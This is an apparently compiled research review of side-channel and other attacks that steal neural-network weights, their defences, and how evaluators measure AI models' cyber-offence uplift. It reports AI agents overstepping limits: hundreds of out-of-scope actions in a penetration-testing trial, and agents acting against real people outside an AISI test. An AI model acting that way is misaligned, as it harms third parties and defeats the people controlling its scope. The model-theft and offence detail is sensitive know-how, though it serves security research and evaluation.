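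Recovering only some of the weights can also help an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest. The more layers they recovered, the fewer labelled images they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The partial copies also made it easier to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes.

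Sometimes only a small part of a model is secret. Many developers adapt a public language model with LoRA, a method that leaves the public weights unchanged and adds a correction to each large table of weights. Each correction is the product of two narrow tables. For a 2,048 by 2,048 table of weights and narrow tables of width 8, the developer trains 32,768 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief who has the public model needs only the corrections.

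### The published record

Lejla Batina and colleagues started this line of work in 2019 with *CSI NN*, an attack on microcontrollers. They used the correlation attack that works on ciphers, but tested candidate weights instead of candidate keys.

Batina's group at Radboud University later moved to graphics processors, first in *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) and then in *Kraken*. Other teams attacked hardware built for neural networks. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), first published in December 2024, targets Google's Edge TPU, a low-power accelerator. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) targets AMX, the matrix unit in Intel's recent server processors.

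| Work | Device | Access needed | What it recovered | Network | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues, 2019 | Microcontrollers | Probe near the chip, known inputs | Architecture; 7 bits of each 32-bit weight | Small networks | Correlation |
| Horvath and colleagues, BarraCUDA | Nvidia Jetson Nano | Opened device, known inputs, an identical device to practise on | 9,564 weights and biases, from two layers | About 5 million weights, set at random | Correlation |
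| Horvath and colleagues, BarraCUDA | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | As above | 316 weights, from one layer | As above | Correlation |
| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | Probe near the chip, ability to run other models on it | All layer settings, no weights | Image classifiers with up to about 26 million weights | Templates |
| Dizani and colleagues | Intel server processor | Ordinary account on the server, queries to the network | Which of 64 weights are zero | One layer | Timing statistics |
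| Horvath and colleagues, Kraken | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | Exposed chip, chosen inputs | All 288 weights of one layer | Two layers | Correlation |
| Horvath and colleagues, Kraken | Nvidia RTX 4090 | Antenna a metre away, behind glass | Short lists of candidates for three weights | Llama 3.2 1B, over a billion weights | Correlation |

Several of these results are weaker than they look. Kurian and colleagues note that Batina's team learned about the network's structure on the 32-bit microcontroller but failed to recover its weights. TPUXtract recovers no weights, and its reported accuracy of 99.91% refers to layer settings, such as the number and size of filters.

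The Llama result in the last row is the only one that involves a language model. Kraken assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in a group of eight and looked for the eighth, once in each of three weight tables, using two million recordings. The correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. Kraken describes exploiting this leak as "not yet practical".

Other attacks on accelerators have stopped at the first layers. Kurian and colleagues mention an attack on a commercial AMD-Xilinx accelerator that recovered the weights of two layers. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) mentions an attack on a highly parallel accelerator that worked only for filters with one input channel and one output channel.

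### Where machine learning comes in

All the weight attacks in the 2024 survey by Horvath, Lauret and colleagues use correlation or a closely related method, and none needs a neural network. In the attacks on ciphers, neural networks helped most when the device used masking or the traces shifted in time. The attackers in the survey know the inputs and target devices without countermeasures, so they have no random masks to overcome.

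Traces can be shifted on graphics processors, which run many tasks in parallel and don't always start them in the same order. A network might handle these shifts better than classical methods. BarraCUDA instead realigned its recordings, which took a day or two. Skipping that step would save little time compared with the ten days spent recording on the Jetson Nano.

*Guess My Weight* (2026) applies a profiled attack to floating-point weights. In this setting, template attacks would be the natural baseline for a trained network.

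Machine learning has played a larger part in recovering architectures. Several teams trained classifiers to recognise common designs from a trace. Kurian and colleagues argue that this approach fails on any layer setting missing from the training data, and that there are too many possible settings to cover in advance. They instead use a classical method, building templates during the attack and working through the network one layer at a time. This takes more computing during the attack, but it works on previously unseen models, including targets that the machine-learning methods had missed.

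### Why weights are harder to read than keys

Qaiss and colleagues tested the limits of correlation attacks by simulating an attacker who sees, without noise, how many bits are 1, or how many flip, at every step of the calculation. Such an attacker recovers a full AES key from fewer than ten traces. Against a small image classifier with about 550,000 weights, the attacker still got some weights wrong after 150,000 traces.

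One reason is rounding. A network multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the result to a running total:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + w_i x_i$$

The chips usually store these numbers in 16 bits, which gives about three significant decimal digits. The next number the format can hold after 0.5 is about 0.5005. If the input is 1 and the running total is 8, a weight of 0.5 should give a new total of 8.5, and a weight of 0.5005 should give 8.5005. But between 8 and 16 the format can only hold multiples of about 0.008, so the chip stores 8.5 in both cases. The two weights then leak identically, and no measurement with that input can tell them apart. In long sums, neighbouring candidates gave the same total for nearly every input.

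Attackers targeting AES don't have this problem because its S-box turns a small difference in the key into a large difference in the output. Designers added the S-box to hide the relation between key and output, but it also makes wrong key candidates easy to rule out.

Later layers are also harder to recover. A cipher's data looks random throughout, whereas an image classifier gradually discards the differences between pictures until only a label remains. The values in its later layers therefore vary less, and the attacker gets fewer distinct observations from the same number of traces. In one network, about 500 traces were enough to recover the second layer approximately, but the third took 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

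A working copy is much easier to get than the exact weights. For the small classifier, an attacker needed only 5,000 noise-free traces to make a copy as accurate as the original. That number rises quickly for deeper networks, as the table shows.

| Target | Secret values | Layers | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 key, exact | 16 bytes | attack on one step | fewer than 10 |
| Small classifier, working copy | about 550,000 weights | 8 | 5,000 |
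| VGG-11, working copy | about 9.7 million weights | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, working copy | about 11 million weights | 21 | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have a similar number of weights, so they differ mainly in depth. The attack on ResNet-18 failed even though its computing cost more than $5,000.

An extracted copy of a network can work despite small errors in its weights because many of those errors disappear as the network runs. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, rounding removed the difference from over 80% of the running totals within a few steps. ReLU, an operation that turns negative numbers into zero, removes other errors. However, when the 2024 survey simulated inaccurate weights by adding random noise, deeper networks lost accuracy sooner. Real extraction errors differ from random noise because many fall on weights whose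 exact value hardly matters.

### Adding realistic noise

When Qaiss and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits to the simulated measurements, the small classifier needed about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With a standard deviation of 8 bits it needed about 400,000, and with 16 bits even 800,000 were not enough.

The noise in the BarraCUDA recordings had an estimated standard deviation equivalent to about 850 bits. If the 16 bits of a stored number were random, the number of 1s among them would have a variance of 4, so the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 4/850², or six millionths. BarraCUDA still succeeded because it used up to 20 million traces.

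The BarraCUDA experiments were also easier than an actual theft because the team attacked weights it had set at random, which turn out to be poor stand-ins for trained ones. Qaiss and colleagues reproduced the attack in simulation with 12.24 million traces. They then attacked a trained version of the same network, letting an error on one weight affect the next, as it would in a real theft.

| Simulated attack at the estimated noise level | First layer | Second layer |
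|---|---|---|
| Random weights, earlier weights supplied | 741 of 864 correct | 220 of 288 correct |
| Trained weights, nothing supplied | 293 of 864 correct | 5 of 288 correct |

Three of the people behind this test, Horvath, Batina and Yuval Yarom, had also worked on the BarraCUDA paper, where they wrote that extracting a full model was beyond their own computing resources but not those of a well-funded company or state. The later paper concludes that more traces and better measurements are unlikely to be enough, and that full recovery needs new techniques.

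Kraken improved the technique in the meantime by modelling the combined power use of 32 parallel tasks instead of one. It typically needed a few hundred thousand traces per weight, while the earlier team had often needed millions. But Kraken again recovered only a single layer of a small network, and its attacker chose the inputs. Choosing the inputs is harder with language models, because a fixed table converts each word into numbers before the first layer.

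### The distance to a large language model

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, about 18 million times the 9,564 that BarraCUDA recovered. GPT-3 also has 96 layers to ResNet-18's 21, and its layers are more complex, so depth would be a problem even if the number of weights were not.

Once the recordings were ready, BarraCUDA needed about six minutes of computing time for each 16-bit weight, so recovering 9,564 weights takes about 40 days on one graphics card. At that speed, recovering GPT-3's weights would take two million years. Splitting the work among a million cards would cut that to two years, assuming every layer is as easy to recover as the first.

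Rakin writes on the SIGARCH blog that exactly recovering a large network is "practically impossible" with existing side-channel attacks. He adds that none of them can recover weights predictably at the scale of language models, and that recovering every weight may be too ambitious even for a smaller vision model. This is his personal view, not the ACM's, but it has some credibility because he co-wrote DeepSteal, an attack that recovers part of a network's weights by causing errors in a computer's memory.

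Stealing only the LoRA weights narrows the gap but does not close it. One correction table of the size described above has 32,768 numbers, more than three times BarraCUDA's total, and a language model adapted this way usually has dozens of such tables. The attacker would also have to recover them from deep inside the model.

### Coarse information about weights

Rakin's main reason for continuing this research is that a thief may not need the exact weights. Someone training a copy could benefit from coarser facts, such as how many weights are zero, which are negative, and how many bits the chip uses for each. These facts may become easier to observe because chips increasingly take shortcuts that depend on them.

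The attack on Intel's matrix unit recovers this kind of information. It works because multiplications involving zeros finish sooner. A program of 1,000 multiplications took about 54,000 processor cycles when no values were zero and about 39,000 when all were. An attacker with an ordinary account on the same server could time the network's answers and find out which weights were zero. After five minutes the method was right 60% of the time, and after 50 minutes it classified all 64 weights correctly. Dizani and colleagues reported the flaw to Intel, which confirmed it.

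The attack needs no physical access, no shared cache and no view of the network's detailed output, so a cloud customer could in principle use it against another customer. But it took 50 minutes to learn which of 64 weights were zero, or about 77 bits an hour. At that rate, doing the same for a billion-weight model would take nearly 1,500 years. The experiment also used a network with one layer, whereas the timing of a real model combines the effects of many layers.

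Nobody has yet established how much such facts help an attacker steal a model. Rakin calls for research on this and notes that an attacker would usually have to combine the facts with part of the owner's training data, which cloud customers keep private. The partial recoveries by Qaiss and colleagues reduced the data needed to copy a model, but they consisted of actual weights from whole layers.

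### Shared servers and confidential computing

Cloud servers run programs for several customers at once, and those programs share caches and other parts of the processor. According to Rakin, attackers have used this shared hardware to recover many kinds of network architecture, but no existing method recovers the weights of large models.

Cloud companies also sell a defence called confidential computing. The processor encrypts a customer's memory and isolates the customer's program, so that even the cloud company's staff and software shouldn't be able to read that memory. Intel offers this for single programs (SGX) and for whole virtual machines (TDX). Confidential computing matters for model weights because an ordinary server has to hold them unencrypted in memory while it uses them.

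Side channels weaken the protection that Intel SGX gives to neural networks. Dizani and colleagues say that SGX doesn't stop their timing attack. Park (2026), in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, recovered the layer types and settings, but not the weights, of networks running inside SGX by measuring how long individual instructions took. Park's method uses neural networks to interpret the timings, which makes it one of the few attacks here that depend on deep learning.

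In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) found software side channels in TDX. The processor encrypts each customer's memory under a different key, but its caches ignore the key when two programs use the same memory address. Activity in a protected machine can therefore push another program's data out of the cache, which the other program can detect as a delay. Hornetz and colleagues suggest storing the key's number with the cached data.

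In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server attaches cheap hardware to its memory. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix, worked against servers with current DDR5 memory and used equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers obtained keys that an Intel processor uses to prove to a remote customer that its protected environment is genuine. With such a key, an attacker could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and the customer might then send it the weights. Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

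These attacks avoid the problem of scale because they recover a short key, not billions of weights. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, RAND's analysis of model theft includes a category in which attackers use side channels to steal the key that gives access to the weights. The best attacks in earlier sections recovered key bytes from a single trace.

An attacker still has to get close to the server, which in a data centre usually means being an employee, a contractor or the operator itself. Confidential computing is partly meant to protect against these people, so the 2025 attacks matter more to customers who distrust their cloud company than to companies that run their own data centres.

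### Other ways to steal a model

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the US policy research organisation RAND, is the most detailed public analysis of weight theft. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could use each one. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

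| Route | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side channel on the weights | The device, or a program on the same server | The architecture, or a small share of the weights | Noise, depth and the number of weights |
| Side channel on a key | Physical access to a server | Possibly all the weights | Reaching the server |
| Insider | A job with access to the weights | All the weights | Monitoring, and limits on who has access |
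| Network theft | A way into the systems that store the weights | All the weights | Security of those systems, and limits on outgoing data |
| Queries | A customer account | A copy that behaves alike, or a small part of the weights | Limits on queries and on detail in the answers |

An insider or network intruder who copies the weight file gets every weight exactly. GPT-3's weights in 16-bit form take up about 350 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection transfers in about 47 minutes. The BarraCUDA calculation came to two million card-years, so an attacker with another option is unlikely to choose direct side-channel recovery.

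Attacks that only query a network need even less access. Cryptanalysts have recovered the exact weights of small networks from their answers alone, but Qaiss and colleagues note that those attacks depend on very precise arithmetic, usually 64 bits, and on simple designs. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two large commercial OpenAI models, a small part of each, for less than $20 in queries. The Kraken team observes that companies can respond to such attacks by limiting queries or adding noise to the answers, neither of which stops a physical leak.

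Attackers can also combine side channels with queries. Qaiss and colleagues describe work by Benoît Coqueret and others that uses electromagnetic measurements to detect whether individual units in a network are active, then uses that information in a query-based attack to recover the weights. This widened the range of designs that such attacks can handle.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the comparison from weights to the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better, and lists 44 ways to steal them. Seeing a screen or having a brief conversation is sometimes enough. A model's architecture is this kind of knowledge, and it is also what side channels recover most reliably. For a large AI company, an employee who talks about the architecture is therefore probably a greater danger to it than an attacker who picks up electromagnetic signals with an antenna.

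### Who is exposed

Models on edge devices are the most exposed to side-channel attacks. Edge devices, such as cameras, cars and medical equipment, run a network locally instead of sending the data to a data centre. Their networks are small, and an attacker can buy the device, open it, run it for weeks and practise on an identical one. Horvath, Lauret and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine.

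Such a device can also leak people's data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered inputs from Google's Edge TPU through its electromagnetic emissions. They point out that these devices often handle medical images or biometric data, and are accessible enough for attacks that aren't feasible in a data centre.

A side channel may not be the easiest way to recover weights, even from an edge device. Kurian and colleagues' overview includes an attack on an Intel accelerator stick in which researchers read the weights directly from its memory after switching off the power. A manufacturer that leaves weights unencrypted in memory gains little from protecting the calculation against power analysis.

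In a data centre, the attacker has to get past guards and cameras, and the machines are harder to measure. A large model runs on many graphics processors, each with many more parallel units than a Jetson board. BarraCUDA predicts that an attack on this hardware would need several probes and cost more. The realistic side-channel risks in a data centre are that other customers' programs can learn something about the model's architecture, and that people with physical access may try to extract keys.

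### Defences for weights

Masking works for weights much as it does for keys. The chip draws a fresh random number $r$ for each run and uses

$$w x = (w - r)\,x + r\,x$$

so that it never handles the weight $w$ itself. With two shares, the chip does twice as many multiplications. The ReLU step doesn't split this way and costs more. The method also needs whole-number arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock face, because only then does $w - r$ look completely random. Floating-point numbers don't behave like that, so designers have to convert the network first.

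This overhead is hardest to accommodate on edge devices, because manufacturers choose their chips for speed and low power. These devices are also the most exposed to attack. MaskedNet, a 2020 research chip design, used masking for neural networks, and *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) examines adding side-channel protection to Google's existing Edge TPUs.

Some defences add less overhead. A metal shield blocks emissions that an antenna could pick up from a distance, but it doesn't help against someone who can open the case. Shuffling the order of the multiplications also makes an attack harder. Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and advised users to prevent physical access, but a manufacturer can't expect the buyer of its camera or drone to do that on its behalf.

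Dizani and colleagues propose countering the timing leak in Intel's matrix unit by keeping the unit permanently active, since the timing differences are large only after it has been idle. In their tests this raised power use by 2.6% to 12.3% but did not slow the calculations. Random delays would also hide the differences, but they would slow the network's answers. Adding noise to the network's outputs doesn't help, because the attacker measures only how long they take.

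Companies with very large models get more from ordinary security than from masking every multiplication. RAND's 2024 advice includes keeping the weights on fewer systems, giving fewer people access to them, and using confidential computing to protect them during use. The 2025 attacks mean that confidential computing works only as long as nobody can tamper with the servers.

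## What the record implies for evaluating AI cyber-offence

Evaluators now test whether general AI systems can break into company networks on their own. An intruder could steal a model's weights by breaking into a network. These tests are very different from side-channel experiments, but their results also depend on the baseline and on how hard someone searched for a successful attack.

### How evaluators measured uplift in 2026

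Most evaluations use tasks with a definite solution. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the attacker has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a program or a small system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the share of apprentice-level cyber tasks that models completed rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by late 2025. Another benchmark, ExploitBench, gives the model a known flaw and tests whether it can develop a complete working attack. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used it to compare the Chinese model Kimi K3 with others in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

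Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which an attack takes many steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In spring 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both attacks. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the corporate network and 3 of 10 on the industrial control system, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model already had access to them when it started.

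AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits of the result. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

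A second way to score a model is to compare it with experts' working time. AISI assigns each task in its narrow suite the time an expert would need, based on timing experts for over a third of the tasks and on estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, which AISI sets at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes when AISI allowed it 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

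Other groups get similar rates. AISI puts the doubling time at 4.2 months for software engineering, using results from METR, a non-profit that introduced this kind of measure. Lyptus Research timed ten security professionals and found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimated that the best public models of early 2026 could do tasks that take experts about three hours. That figure is for 50% reliability, so it isn't directly comparable with AISI's 16 minutes.

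Trials with people measure uplift directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one that AISI commissioned RAND to run between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and asked everyone to complete three attack chains. Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI.

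A later trial, reported in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect. The researchers matched 40 people with experience of penetration testing, the authorised search for weaknesses in a client's systems, into 20 pairs. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use an AI coding agent. Each person had eight hours on an identical copy of a network and earned 1 to 8 points for each weakness they found, depending on its severity. The researchers also let the AI agent work alone for eight hours.

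| | People without AI (20) | People with AI (20) | AI agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.8 | 66.0 | 76 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | no |
| Actions outside the permitted scope, in total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

Finally, some evaluators estimate how AI changes the time, effort and knowledge an attack requires. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's method in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They studied more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and attacks on unknown flaws. They then split each attack into stages and identified the bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most time, effort or knowledge. The evaluator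 tests a model on the bottlenecks and combines the results into a score for how much easier it would make the attack.

The focus on bottlenecks matters because speeding up a short stage saves little time. Suppose an attack has four stages that take a specialist 1, 1, 10 and 1 days. A model that halves the three short stages saves 1.5 of the 13 days, while one that halves only the long stage saves 5.

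Companies use such results to decide how to release a model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of testing Astra, it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its safety framework. In September it confirmed the rating and released the model with stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model with this rating, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them with little human direction.

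### Uplift figures depend on the baseline

The baseline depends on the attacker's skill and the other methods available. On ASCAD, a neural network needs many fewer attack traces than a standard template attack, but no fewer than the five-minute attack. The measured uplift therefore depends largely on which baseline the evaluator chooses.

The trial by Yu and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline matters. People with AI scored 39 points more on average than people without it, but 10 points less than the AI agent working alone. However, 13 of the 20 people with AI got into the internal network, and the agent did not. The highest score went to someone working without AI, so AI shows no gain when the baseline is the best individual. The agent ran only once, so its score could easily have been higher or lower.

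A baseline without any AI also describes fewer and fewer attackers. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 95% had used language-model tools for that work in the previous year. To judge the effect of releasing a new model, an evaluator should compare it with the models that people already have. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best models with downloadable weights were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Someone who can already download such a model gains only those 4 to 7 months of progress from a new closed model, far less than someone who has used no AI.

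Critics of strong baselines object that novices don't have the best classical tools or couldn't use them. Few people could have devised the five-minute attack or obtained the masks it needs. An evaluator who compared AI only with expert attacks would report no uplift for a tool that turned thousands of beginners into competent attackers. Creating that many new attackers may be the more dangerous outcome.

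The objection is right about novices, but figures still need a stated baseline. A novice's baseline is what a novice can do with free downloads, which include some classical tools, such as the library used in the five-minute attack. Yu and colleagues gave people with and without AI the same attack machine, which ran a standard collection of penetration-testing software. An expert's baseline is different, and the evaluator can publish both.

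It isn't yet clear whether AI helps novices or skilled attackers more. On the easiest attack chain in the RAND trial, AI raised the completion rate of novices by 18 percentage points and that of technically trained people by 5, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. If half of the 157 participants had been novices, there would have been about 39 with AI and 39 without, and with completion rates near 50% the margin of error on the difference would have been about 22 points. Results from a contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggest that skilled people gain more. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones, among 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without. The teams weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

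### A failed attack is weak evidence without a thorough search

Whether an attack succeeds often depends on how many approaches the attacker tries, so an evaluator who tries fewer than a real attacker would can fail where the attacker succeeds. A failed attack in an evaluation is therefore evidence of safety only against attackers who put in no more effort than the evaluator did. Side-channel evaluators face this problem whenever only a few of the neural networks in a search can recover the key.

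With AI agents, the effort consists mainly of tokens, repeated attempts, and the software that lets the model run commands and keep notes. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular tested models with much larger token budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For example, AISI says a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which works out at about 5.4 points per doubling.

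Older tests had much lower limits. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed Gemini 2.0 Flash 30 commands per challenge, and it solved 11 of 50, including one of the 12 hard ones. Irregular later allowed up to 1,000 turns. AISI found that many models from early 2025 soon got stuck whatever the budget, so the tighter limit probably made little difference then, but it would give misleading results with current models.

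RAND's challenges show how quickly a failure can go out of date. Participants had eight hours, and half of them also had the leading chatbots of 2025, but almost none finished the harder chains. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands itself, later solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with models from early 2026. The runs cost less than $20 in all, and the prompts contained no real cyber knowledge. RAND published the trial on May 28 and the retest on June 25. Both the model and the software around it had changed, so the retest can't show which mattered more.

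A serious objection to discounting failed attacks is that evaluators can't search forever. If no failure ever counted, no test could show that a model was safe. Longer searches also become expensive. At 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens, raising the success rate in AISI's example from 30% to 50% would take about 13 times as many tokens. Evaluators have to pay for this on many tasks, with several attempts at each, while an attacker pays only for the target of interest.

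Evaluators also work under restrictions that attackers ignore. During one of AISI's cyber tests in 2026, agents with internet access acted against real people outside the test. AISI had given the agents that access to match what an attacker would have, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened control over the internet connection, and could resume most of its work by October. Tests run under these tighter controls may understate what an attacker's agent could do.

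The reply is that an evaluator can make a limited claim and attach the effort to it. After $n$ independent attempts without a success, the success rate per attempt is, with 95% confidence, no higher than

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, and 100 failures in 100 attempts with a rate of up to about 3%. If a model succeeded in 2% of attempts, an evaluator who tried ten times would see only failures about four times out of five. An attacker who tried 100 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. At $10 an attempt, about what AISI paid on average with the 50-million-token limit, the 100 attempts would cost $1,000.

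The evaluator can also choose how large a budget to give each attempt. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts get far enough to succeed, then rises once extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail. AISI advises setting the budget near the lowest point. An evaluator could then report, for instance, that a model had no success in 100 attempts at the most economical budget. Others could check that claim, but it would soon be out of date. On Zero Energy, the median cost of a solution fell by about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

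An attacker on a defended network can't always try 100 times, because each failure may raise an alarm. The attacker is then limited by the number of attempts, just as a side-channel attack on a payment card is limited by the number of runs. Evaluators who know that limit can allow the AI the same number of attempts.

A company can also act before the search is finished. OpenAI based its August decision on what it could not rule out. That standard requires evidence that a model lacks a capability, and a short series of failures would not have been enough.

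### Benchmarks saturate and transfer imperfectly

Good systems eventually reach a benchmark's top score, after which it can't measure further progress. A benchmark also covers only some conditions, so a score can overstate how well a system would do against a real target. ASCAD has both problems. Attacks on it have long needed only one trace to recover the key, and networks trained on one chip often did worse on another.

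The AI benchmarks reached this point faster. The longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps the scores comparable, but they understate what the models can do. METR (2026) had to extend its own set of software tasks because most took people eight hours or less.

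A perfect benchmark score can hide contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the solutions during training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen solutions to the older flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's figures.

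| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| New version, flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% | 3.4 |

Astra looks slightly better than its predecessor on the old test and more than three times as good on the new one. The scores don't show whether contamination or more difficult flaws caused the drop. During the second test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. ExploitBench measures what a model can do with a flaw it has been given, so its score doesn't reflect the ability to find new ones.

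It is harder to check whether results transfer to real networks. AISI's older ranges and Zero Energy had no defenders. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the agent working alone found more weaknesses than the average person with AI but never got past the outer part of the network. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that useful tests will probably need active defenders, which raise the cost and make the results depend on the defenders' skill.

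Defenders of benchmarks can answer that a test with an artificial setting still ranks systems, and that a ranking is often all a government or a company needs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, one of its benchmarks, rose from 27% to 59%. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware without planted flaws, but it left most medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest class. Benchmarks like these can still separate better models from worse ones. Even Zero Energy ranks the two models that solved it every time, because one took about a third as long as the other.

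Rankings can depend on the test, though. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On the longer ranges, it performed about as well as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. That three-month difference is a large part of the gap, which AISI puts at 4 to 7 months. A ranking also can't establish whether a model can break well-protected systems, which is the question behind OpenAI's "Critical" level. To determine that, an evaluator also needs evidence about the systems.

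### Savings in labour can matter more than efficiency

Side-channel papers mostly report efficiency, such as the number of traces per key, but there is a case for paying more attention to labour. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that attackers have struggled to assemble enough experts to run sophisticated operations at scale, and that AI will expand what they can do mainly by easing that shortage. If expert time is the scarce resource, a tool that replaces it allows more attacks even if individual attacks don't improve.

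In an invented example, a specialist needs a week to break into a small company's network, which costs $4,000 at $100 an hour. The average victim yields $1,000, so nobody would attack such companies for profit. A tool that makes the specialist three times as fast lowers the cost to about $1,300, and the attack still doesn't pay. If an agent can do the work alone for $150 a run and succeeds one time in four, the cost per success is $600. Such companies then become profitable targets, and the number of attacks no longer depends on the number of specialists.

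Published results partly fit this pattern. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, AI improved the typical participant's performance much more than the best participant's. The share of participants who reached the internal network was 15% without AI and 65% with it. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, and suggest that AI gave people the basic skills and motivation to continue. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues judged that AI mainly added speed and scale and did not yet enable breakthroughs.

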